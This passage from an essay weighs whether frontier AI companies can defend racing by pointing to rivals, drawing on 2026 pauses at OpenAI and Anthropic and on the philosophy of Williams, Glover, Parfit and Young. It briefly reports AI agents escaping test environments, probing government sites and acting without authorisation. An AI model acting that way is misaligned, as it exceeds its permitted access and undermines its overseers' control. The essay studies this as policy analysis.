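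The two chief executives differed over the law. Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust rules so that companies could coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation before addressing safety. Both could be right, because a company may need a waiver to agree on a pace with its rivals but not to improve its own safeguards. Altman's remark makes it harder for OpenAI to blame the law if it fails to take safety measures it could have taken alone.

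A month later, OpenAI was still leaving the question of pace largely to joint action. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers to act together, and for governments to change developers' incentives and help them monitor one another. The company made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and said those on pacing would follow soon.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Both companies eventually held back some work without waiting for an agreement. Many of these steps were responses to incidents in which AI agents got past the limits of their test or training environments and reached outside computer systems.

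OpenAI was the first to act. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that by early August the company was slowing work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Later that month, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the company's concern to one of the incidents and to early evidence about Astra. The *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause about rivals, also sets the threshold that Astra seemed to be approaching. In this case OpenAI's own rule made it more careful, even though its rivals had not slowed down.

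OpenAI paused again in September. For 11 days, until 1 October, it suspended training, evaluation and any use of outside tools by its most powerful models, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It also decided not to restart the training run in which the problem had occurred, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

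Customers would have noticed very little. ChatGPT kept working throughout, and four days after announcing the suspension, OpenAI released a new model that it rated critical for cybersecurity, as the French site Le Recul pointed out in *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). OpenAI released more models in November.

Anthropic's main step was a delay to pretraining, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The company moved the start from November to at least January so it had time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard "than we had at that time". He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

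According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into further capabilities.

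Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept selling new models, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But some of its caution also affected customers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company had also delayed the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model until it had done more testing.

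Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". If Anthropic lost six weeks of progress, that would be nearly half of a three-month lead, while OpenAI's 11 days would be about an eighth. But Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Lifland estimates that the real delay is only a few days.

Rivals copied some of these steps more readily than others.

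| Step | Who announced it | Response from rivals by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Anthropic, 12 September | OpenAI promised the same |
| 11-day halt to the most capable training | OpenAI, 25 September | No public match; Anthropic stopped some non-essential training after incidents of its own |
| Delay of at least six weeks to pretraining | Anthropic, 30 November | No public match |
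| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic, 30 November | No public match |

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman called for limits on how far superintelligent AI could surpass people. He also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, described OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. On 3 December, Rojas wrote that OpenAI and Google had kept updating their models frequently.

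OpenAI had quickly matched the promise that would slow a company down relatively little, but no rival had matched Anthropic's delay. This is what one would expect if competition makes companies reluctant to lose time. However, rivals had only had a few days to respond, and OpenAI could reasonably say that it had already taken its own pauses.

### How much did competition explain?

The best evidence that competition held Anthropic back is the gap between the waiting period Amodei proposed for the law and the one Anthropic adopted. He proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The company, the date and the danger are the same in both cases, and the most obvious difference is that a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

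Even so, other explanations are possible. Nolan describes the 14 days as a trial, and a company might sensibly start with a short wait to see what problems it causes. Amodei may also have proposed a high number because he expected legislators to reduce it. If Anthropic lengthened its own wait as soon as competitors adopted one, the case that competitive pressure had kept it short would be much stronger.

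OpenAI's pauses count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. It stopped training its most capable models twice in three months, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported, without a promise from anyone else to do the same. The pauses are less surprising if OpenAI itself bore part of the risk. It had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it would have been blamed more than its rivals for another incident. A company has a selfish reason to prevent accidents that people will trace back to it. Competition might then limit how long it pauses without preventing it from pausing.

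A more cynical explanation is that caution attracts investors. In June, Anthropic called for the option of a slowdown days after it reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. According to an analysis from Fudan University (2026), the timing led observers to connect the company's safety message with its efforts to attract investors. The November delay came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following a record sale that raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

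That rise suggests that investors don't always punish caution, and it contrasts sharply with the imagined loss of $2 billion a day. Investors may believe that customers will pay more for a company they trust. They may equally have decided that six weeks was too short to matter, or been responding to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts dismissed. We can't tell which explanation is right from one day's share price. A delay with a planned end is also a much smaller threat to investors than one that lasts until researchers solve a hard problem.

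The timing is also ambiguous. Anthropic had already sold its shares, so the rise brought it no extra money. But if it had feared that the delay would frighten buyers, it would have had good reason to announce it after the sale. Moving more than 100 skilled people away from building models is harder to dismiss as publicity, because they could have been improving the products that bring in revenue. OpenAI said it would put off its own listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, which also looks like a real sacrifice if safety was the reason for the delay.

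The companies faced pressure from staff and campaigners as well as from rivals and investors. The September calls followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Shortly before Anthropic's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the debut more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. A company that needs to keep its researchers may slow down to satisfy them, even if competition for customers pushes it to move faster.

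All this makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition. Within about six months, the models became more capable, agents escaped their test environments, staff spoke out and one of the companies went public. There is also no similar company without rivals to compare them with. Records of the options that executives considered and rejected would help, especially if they showed a company turning down a longer delay because of a named competitor. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the companies took rivals into account, because they wrote rivals into their rules, but how much more slowly they would have moved without competition is largely guesswork.

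### Whether talk created the race

Talk of a race may also create some of the pressure to race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), a paper mainly about the United States and China, Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there was little evidence that China was racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and that the story of such a race could help bring one about. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had already distinguished the dangers of a real AI race from those of race rhetoric, which can discourage cooperation and careful deliberation even if no race is under way.

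In an assurance game, a false belief that the other side is racing can be enough to start a real race, because each side's precautions alarm the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a belief would make little difference.

Amodei's critics accuse him of contributing to this. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his picture of democracies in an arms race with autocracies will be very profitable for his company and makes a world war fought with AI more likely. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about restricting exports to China but thinks such an adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes. He also objects that Amodei rules out doing much to slow down on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

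Amodei's position has partly changed since then. In September he argued that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast would give up relatively little strategic advantage, and he compared an agreement on speed to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. In November he still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If slowing down gives up so little advantage, the threat from China justifies less haste than his warnings might suggest.

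The objection from rhetoric is strongest when there is little evidence about a rival. A government's long-term intentions are hard to observe, so people can easily imagine the worst. Competition between American companies is easier to observe in their frequent releases, their hiring of one another's staff and the short gaps between their models. Talk of a race with China may still intensify that competition, by giving each company a patriotic reason to move fast and lawmakers a reason not to interfere, but it could hardly be the only cause.

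If pessimistic talk can start a race, hopeful talk might help stop one. That gives the September endorsements some value even before anyone acted on them, because each executive learned that the others were at least willing to say they wanted to slow down. But saying so commits a company to little, and a rival would learn much more from a delay that was expensive and easy to verify.

### The race to the top

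Anthropic's main answer to the charge that it feeds the race is that competition can also spread good practices. Amodei says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that its detailed reports on risk help the public oversee the industry. He adds that responsible practices attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to match them. His argument is not that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

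Amodei's most specific evidence is about recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He reports a similar effect, less often, with customers and the media.

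This mechanism is believable because companies compete fiercely for few researchers and can change a policy more easily than they can find a new expert. But the evidence is the recollection of an executive with a strong interest in the conclusion. He doesn't name the practices or say which companies adopted them, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it.

The spread of safety policies is a better documented case. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI followed with the first *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. This looks like a race to the top, but the companies may have been responding to governments as much as to Anthropic. The British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and many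 of them made further commitments at a second summit in Seoul the following May.

The same policies later converged on a loophole. Anthropic added its footnote about less careful developers in October 2024, and OpenAI included its own exception six months later. The order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI copied the exception or the original policy. But if companies watch each other's rules closely enough for good ones to spread, loopholes can spread the same way.

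OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators is perhaps the strongest example, because Altman made it in direct response to Amodei's essay. The example would be stronger if OpenAI gave evaluators as much access as Anthropic does and let them publish their findings. Anthropic's delay would be harder for a rival to copy, because the rival would have to give up time as well as some privacy.

Any such benefits have to be weighed against the effect of Anthropic's own progress. Amodei says the strategy works best for the company in the lead, though it works to some extent for others, and staying in the lead requires speed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Some safety researchers who have broken with the company argue that it has pushed the industry closer to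 recursive self-improvement. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Nobody has yet convincingly shown whether the good practices that rivals adopted because of Anthropic outweigh the speed it led them to gain.

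## Is each company's conduct defensible given the others?

A company's conduct can be defensible in three senses. It can be the company's best reply to what its rivals are doing. It can be excusable, meaning that the company did wrong, but under so much pressure that it deserves little blame. Or it can be justified, meaning that in the circumstances the company did nothing wrong.

A builder who pays bribes because all his competitors do may be making the best reply to their conduct. He wins contracts he would otherwise lose, but he has no justification and not much of an excuse. A clerk who hands over customers' records because someone is threatening her children does have an excuse. The customers still suffer a wrong, though few of them would blame her. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard is justified and needs no excuse, although she should pay for the damage to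 the door.

The two-company example showed only that going Fast can be each company's best reply. It left out what outsiders would lose, so it can't show that going Fast is justified.

Pressure from rivals is a poor excuse. Under the *Model Penal Code*, duress excuses a person who gives in to unlawful force, or the threat of it, that someone of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Losing customers, or even going bankrupt, is nothing like that. Outside the law, people make some allowance for commercial pressure, but mostly for those with few alternatives, and the executives of frontier AI companies have plenty. The pressure might lessen their blame for one hurried decision, but it hardly excuses years spent building something they think could kill everyone. A good moral defence of the companies would have to justify their conduct rather than excuse it.

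### The replacement argument

Companies most often justify their conduct with the replacement argument, which holds that a company may continue because, if it stopped, others no better would take its place. Defenders of the arms trade have long used it. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions an allegation that Prince Charles once defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by arguing that if Britain didn't sell arms, someone else would. Sam Altman made a similar point to Elon Musk in a 2015 email, a few months before they helped found OpenAI. He wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

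Joe Carlsmith gives the most candid version of this defense. He is a philosopher who studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and left in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else may build it anyway. He adds that people can misuse this argument, for example to excuse wanting to be part of the action.

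If Carlsmith is right, the defence depends entirely on the replacement argument. Amodei gives the benefits more weight, but he also believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It would be odd to believe this and also think that the benefits alone justify going as fast as possible.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

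1. If this company stopped, others would build the same dangerous technology anyway.
2. Those others would be less careful.
3. The company's presence therefore makes the outcome better than it would otherwise be.
4. Taking part does no further wrong that would make it impermissible despite the better outcome.

The definition requires only that the others would be "no better", and a company could try to defend its participation on that basis. But if its rivals were exactly as careful, its presence would improve nothing, and it could claim only that its participation does no harm. Amodei and Carlsmith need the stronger claim that the others would be worse.

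### George's job and the size of the industry

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented the now-standard example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children, and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

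Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, would find it obvious that George should take the job. He doubted that it was obvious, or even right. But the first premise of the replacement argument is true in George's case, because somebody will fill the one job, and if George takes it, the zealous chemist doesn't get it.

A new AI company does not fill a vacancy in that way. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk later set up xAI as an alternative to OpenAI, all citing safety as a reason. Google stayed in the field when OpenAI arrived, and OpenAI stayed when Anthropic arrived, so each attempt to create a more responsible developer added a competitor.

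A careful company could make disaster much more likely by entering the race. In the two-company example, a company with no rival would choose Careful, because it would win anyway and Fast would only add danger, so the risk of disaster would be 5%. When a second company arrives, Fast becomes the first one's best reply, and the risk rises to 17% even if the newcomer is always careful. The newcomer could then truthfully say that its rival is reckless and that the world is safer with one careful company in the race than with two reckless ones, even though its own arrival caused the recklessness.

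If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would still race each other, and they would pick up many of its customers and some of its staff. The first premise is therefore more plausible for an established company than for a new one, but it leaves out timing. Others would probably build the technology without Anthropic, though perhaps later and under less pressure, and if Amodei is right about the value of a year or two, that delay would make the outcome considerably safer.

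### When one company seems too small to matter

Some people defend taking part in the race on the simpler ground that one company makes no real difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He accepted that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but he thought people were far too quick to believe that theirs made none.

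Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains a mistake called the "size illusion". A donation won't end a famine, so the donor concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, although it may save a life. A company can make the same mistake by moving from "we can't stop the race" to "it doesn't matter whether we race". If a company's restraint lowered the chance of human extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit would equal saving eight million of the eight billion people alive today.

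Glover's best-known example is about harms too small for anyone to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred baked beans on their plate. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet by the end nobody has any lunch. Glover concluded that when harms add up like this, each person does a fraction of the total harm rather than none, which he called the principle of divisibility. In this case, each bandit's fraction is one whole lunch.

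The pressure to race builds up in much the same way. One extra product launch or one more researcher hired from a rival may not noticeably change any competitor's plans, but hundreds do. A company is still responsible for its share even if nobody can measure it.

The principle doesn't apply where there is a sharp threshold. Once a candidate has won an election, for example, further votes for that candidate change nothing. Similarly, if three companies racing would produce the maximum pressure, a fourth would add none. In most models of AI races, however, more competitors usually mean more danger.

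Glover also pointed to spirals, in which a small act sets off a chain of larger ones. A party that loses votes looks less worth voting for, and so loses more. Haste can spread between rivals in the same way, and restraint may too. A company that dismisses its restraint as futile may therefore overlook most of the effect that restraint would have.

### Whether the others would be less careful

Not every company can truthfully say that its rivals are less careful. If companies differ in how careful they are, the most careful can say it of all the others, those in the middle can say it of some, and the least careful can't say it of any. If all are equally careful, none can say it. This argument therefore can't show that each company's conduct is defensible given what the others do.

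It is easy, and often profitable, to believe that one's own company is the careful one. George at least hears about the other chemist from a third party, whereas AI companies judge their rivals themselves, often without seeing much of what those rivals do. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in the company, since a decision in favour of safety could then cost him a lot of money. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but planned to take the shares for now and think further. He pointed out that leaders have the most equity and the most influence over such decisions. These leaders also have to decide whether the replacement argument still holds.

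The older chemist wants George in the job precisely because he would do it with less zeal. If George turned out to be the most productive chemist in the laboratory, and the weapons arrived two years early because of him, his scruples would do little to make up for it. Anthropic is at or near the front of the field, and METR thinks Anthropic's progress has become much faster. A company in that position has to count the danger it creates by speeding up the whole field, as well as compare its safeguards with those of a careless rival.

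### Whether the company's presence helps

Suppose a company has a 30% chance of being the first to build superintelligence, and its system would be 10 percentage points less likely to cause a disaster than a rival's. If its presence changes nothing else, it lowers the total risk by 3 points. But if its presence also makes everyone hurry, and the haste adds more than 3 points of risk, the world would be better off without it. If the company cuts corners to keep up and its safety advantage shrinks from 10 points to 4, its presence lowers the risk by only 1.2 points, so haste that adds more than 1.2 points would outweigh that benefit.

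Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm on balance. A frontier company can study the most advanced models and publish what it learns, show the public when models behave in frightening ways, and support good regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is less sure than he would like to be, and he distrusts stories in which the company does good at a crippling cost to its business.

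He also notes that imagining a world without Anthropic can mislead if we forget that its employees, including its safety researchers, would be doing something else. They might work at a nonprofit, in government or at another AI company, and might do more good if they were less concentrated in one place. The world with Anthropic should be compared with that one.

An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates this. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. It would be a mistake to stay on the grounds that your share of the hundred lives is twenty-five. The miners will live either way, so you should save the ten.

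Companies discount the harm they do by arguing that others would do it anyway, but they should discount the good they do in the same way. If another company or a university would publish similar safety research, Anthropic's research is partly replaceable too. Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is stronger here, because he thinks he is especially well suited to the work on Claude's character.

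Some critics think the benefits are smaller than the company supposes. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf is also sceptical about the outside evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily, and who earn a fraction of its employees' pay, may end up applying for jobs there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look less like bank supervision than like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the energy company's enormous accounting fraud.

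Others object that the argument considers too few options. One reader of Carlsmith's essay wrote that it seemed to justify not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. Williams admitted that examples like his "arbitrarily cut off and restrict the range of alternative courses of action", and thought this complaint might apply particularly to George. A company also has options besides racing and closing. Carlsmith mentions that Anthropic might one day have to leave the race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away.

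### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Some people would accept the first three premises and still say that a company must not build something that may kill everyone, even to prevent somebody else from doing it more dangerously. Williams gives them a reason. He argued that if only outcomes matter, we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He called this negative responsibility and thought it left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If George makes a nerve gas, he can't pass the responsibility to the chemist who would otherwise have made it.

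In Williams's other example, an army captain is about to have twenty villagers shot. He offers Jim, a foreign visitor, the chance to kill one of them, and promises to let the others go if he does. Williams thought Jim should perhaps accept, but denied that this was obvious.

The AI case partly resembles Jim's. If everyone on Earth faces a 20% risk of dying, and a careful company's presence would cut that to 17%, each person's own chances improve and nobody is sacrificed for anybody else. It is therefore hard to say whom the company wrongs by taking part, at least where extinction is concerned. It is easier with smaller disasters, because a cyberattack using the careful company's model may hurt people whom an attack using a rival's model would not have hurt.

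But the villagers understand the offer and are begging Jim to accept it, whereas nobody has asked the people whose lives the AI companies are risking. Carlsmith went to work for Anthropic even though he thinks no private firm should be able to endanger all of humanity like this. A company that relied on the argument in good faith would at least tell the public plainly how large it thinks the risk is and support giving governments the power to stop it.

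Whether it is right to work for such a company is a partly separate question. Carlsmith thinks a person may be right to do safety work at a company that does more harm than good overall, if that person's own work does more good than harm. This could justify a safety researcher, who like George is joining an organisation that already exists, but it doesn't justify the company. Most of these researchers also don't have George's excuse, that he had a family to feed and no other job to go to. A commenter on LessWrong put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year.

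### Rival states

The replacement argument avoids some of these problems when American companies make it about developers in rival states, because those developers are outside their own group. The US government can regulate all American companies at once, but it has no such power over Chinese ones.

In its strongest form, the argument is that whoever builds superintelligence first might gain a lasting military and economic advantage. An authoritarian government could use that advantage to dominate other countries and make opposition at home impossible, and the damage might be irreversible. Democratic governments can also abuse power, but elections, courts and a free press make this harder. Even a fairly small chance of permanent dictatorship could justify taking considerable risks to prevent it. This is roughly why Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be undesirable as well as infeasible.

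The best reply is that racing may not prevent any of this and brings dangers of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three. The United States might lose the race it helped start. The race might also lead to war, because a country that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may be tempted to strike first. Another reason is that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China. Finally, humans might lose control of the AI, in which case it would matter little which country had built it.

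Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint to beat China could prompt it to start racing. But their evidence about Chinese intentions could quickly become outdated, and governments have reasons to hide such plans, so an American official could reasonably refuse to rely on that evidence alone.

A cautious official still would not need American companies to race each other. The danger from China justifies staying ahead of China, which the companies could do at a common pace. It also gives them a strong reason to protect their models from theft, since a powerful model helps China if Chinese spies can steal it. A Chinese developer can make the same argument about the Americans. Amodei therefore has to show that it would be better for democracies to win. He has a good case when the danger is that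 someone will abuse AI to seize power, but almost none when the danger is losing control of the AI.

The argument from rival states may therefore justify having some frontier AI companies in the United States and having them move with some speed. It does not show that any particular company needs to be one of them or to beat its American competitors.

### Each company is one of the others

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can each defend their conduct by pointing to the other two, so each is part of the emergency that the others cite. These defenses are consistent, and all three companies may be telling the truth about what would happen if they stopped alone. But the justification is strange, because all three can have it only as long as none of them stops relying on it.

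Parfit's work helps to explain what is wrong with it. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating when people achieve the aims it gives them less well if everyone successfully follows it than if nobody does. The rule "do whatever is best for your own company" is self-defeating in this way in a prisoner's dilemma. Parfit thought this was a serious objection to a moral theory, because morality is supposed to be something we can all follow together. He didn't think it refuted self-interest as a theory of what is rational for one person, since such a theory isn't meant to work for everyone at once.

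A company can dismiss Parfit's objection if it claims only to be making its best reply, but not if it claims to be justified. Suppose several companies sincerely follow the rule "make sure that the most responsible company wins, and that company is us". They race each other, and all of them get a more dangerous world than any of them wanted.

A company could escape the objection by aiming for the lowest total risk, whoever wins, which would mean being willing to help a more careful rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. A company that relies on the replacement argument but can't imagine helping any competitor probably cares more about winning than about the risk.

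Carlsmith considers a version of this objection in which Anthropic should act as it would want every company in the race to act. He replies that some developers intend to keep racing whatever anyone else does. Their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't get them to stop by following a rule it wishes they would follow.

He is right that one company's good example won't move a rival that is determined to race. But the reply makes the defence depend only on such rivals. If a competitor would stop if Anthropic did, Anthropic can't cite that competitor as a reason to continue. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit separates true dilemmas, which usually involve very large numbers of people, from cases with only a few nations or corporations. In a small group, what one member does may change what most of the others do, so it isn't clear which choice is in that member's interests. There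 are only a handful of frontier companies, so none of them is entitled to assume that its own choices won't affect its rivals' plans.

Parfit also describes a way out. Trustworthy people can each promise to cooperate on condition that all the others promise too, so nobody has to go first. A company that defends its conduct by pointing to its rivals' behaviour should be ready to make such a promise, and to accept the inspections that would let others believe it, because refusing would show that it doesn't want to stop racing.

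### Emergencies of one's own making

People who help cause an emergency have a weaker claim to plead necessity. The *Model Penal Code* allows a "choice of evils" defence for someone who breaks the law to avoid a greater harm. But someone who recklessly brought about the situation can't use that defence against a charge that requires only recklessness. For example, a man who recklessly starts a forest fire and then burns down a neighbour's barn to stop the fire spreading can't plead necessity if he is charged with recklessly destroying the barn.

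The AI industry is also accused of recklessness, so the comparison is close. Several companies helped create the conditions they now complain about. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in accelerating AI, including through Amodei's work on early versions of GPT at OpenAI. He also discusses evidence that some early investors believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier forward. He thinks the company was genuinely reluctant to push it and made sacrifices to avoid doing so before changing course. If Tegmark is right that the companies also spent years stalling regulation, they did even more to create the emergency.

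However, causing an emergency doesn't settle what someone should do next. If a man starts a fire that threatens a village, and burning a barn is the only way to save the village, he should burn the barn, though we can still blame him for the fire. Similarly, Anthropic might have been wrong to enter the race but right to stay in it now.

This reply works best for a mistake that is over. Williams conceded that examples in moral philosophy begin with the situation already under way, and so "cut off questions about how the agent got into it". But the AI race is still going on, and each more capable model adds to the pressure companies will be under when they build the next one. A company that keeps making the race worse can't treat it as something it merely inherited. At the least, it has a greater duty than an innocent bystander to help end the race, including by giving up some of its profits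 and lead.

### What a short delay proves

OpenAI and Anthropic say they cannot slow down, but in 2026 OpenAI halted its most advanced training for days and Anthropic put off a large training run for at least six weeks. Both companies survived. These pauses seem to support the former Microsoft executive who said "They could just stop", but they do not prove that the constraint was never real.

A company can fairly answer that a short delay by a leader proves little about a long one. A company three months ahead can lose six weeks and still lead, but if it stopped for a year while its rivals continued, it would fall nine months behind and might lose the customers, researchers and influence that made its restraint worthwhile.

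Competition limits a company's choices but doesn't eliminate them. A company with a three-month lead has about three months that it could use for safety work without falling behind. If it doesn't use some of that time, it can't blame its rivals. Because leads are hard to measure, it might reasonably keep some time in reserve, but it should be able to say roughly how long it could delay and why it isn't using more of that time.

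It should also be able to say when it would stop altogether. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition is extremely demanding, because building AI safely could be possible in principle and still far too dangerous to attempt this year. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, gave a more detailed answer in an interview that a commenter quotes under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Speaking for himself, he said he would want no part of it if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause might persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on.

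Karnofsky's answer is sensible, but it shows how hard it is to conclude from the replacement argument that a company should stop. The evidence is likely to be unclear for a long time, and meanwhile a company can always predict that its rivals would ignore a pause. That prediction may well be correct, but it is also the one that saves the company the most money, and a company that never tries a longer pause will never find out whether the prediction was wrong.

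The companies with the best reason to be in the race are the ones that can least often say they had no choice about their speed. A leader has a better claim that its presence matters, because it may well be the company that builds superintelligence and because others pay attention to what it does, but it also has room to slow down. A company at the back has less room, and because it is less likely to build superintelligence first, its caution reduces the total risk by less.

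### Which companies can use the defence

Premise 1 is true of most frontier AI companies most of the time if it means that each company's conduct is its best reply to what its rivals do, but it is mostly false if it means that the rivals' conduct excuses the company's own. Even the first reading may be false of a company with a long lead, or of one that expects a disaster to harm it so much that it would do better to go slowly whatever its rivals did.

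The presence of competitors justifies staying in the race for some companies at most. Such a company would have to be more careful than the competitors who would gain from its departure, and its care would have to remove more danger than its speed adds. It would also have to use whatever lead it has, be honest with the public about the risk, and work seriously for an agreement under which everyone would slow down. Anthropic can plausibly claim to be more careful than those competitors, but whether its care outweighs the danger its speed adds is unknown, and it is hard to be confident when even Carlsmith, who chose to work there, is unsure. OpenAI's pauses and its promise to admit evaluators give it some claim too, though a weaker one if it has long been among the companies resisting regulation.

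The defence fails for the least careful company in the race, whichever that is, and for any company that cites its rivals' haste while opposing limits that would bind them all. It is also very weak for a new entrant that would add a competitor without displacing a worse one. Continuing may best serve these companies' interests given what their rivals are doing, but ordinary blame still applies.

Premise 1 therefore has to be weaker: given what the others are doing, continuing is the best reply for most frontier AI companies, and it may also be justified for a careful few. This version no longer implies that every company's conduct is defensible, so a critic can blame the careless companies individually and still ask whether something is wrong with the industry as a whole.

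## Young's account of structural injustice and whether the AI race fits it

Iris Marion Young wanted to explain how people can suffer an injustice even though nearly everyone who contributes to it acts lawfully and means no harm. She gives her fullest answer in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, five years after her death. If her account fits the AI race, a critic can call the race unjust without proving that any company in it is guilty.

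### Sandy's search for a home

The main example in Young's *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) is Sandy, an invented single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought the city building where she rents and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus, so she looks for somewhere closer to work. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few apartments near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from her job and spends her savings on a down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. Sandy no longer has the money, and she and her children may soon be homeless.

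Nobody in the story has broken the law or treated Sandy badly, and she has done nothing wrong herself. Young still calls her difficulties an injustice, and not just a misfortune like being struck by lightning, because social arrangements cause them. A city that leaves housing to the market and has little large-scale non-profit building will predictably have too few decent homes that people on low wages can afford.

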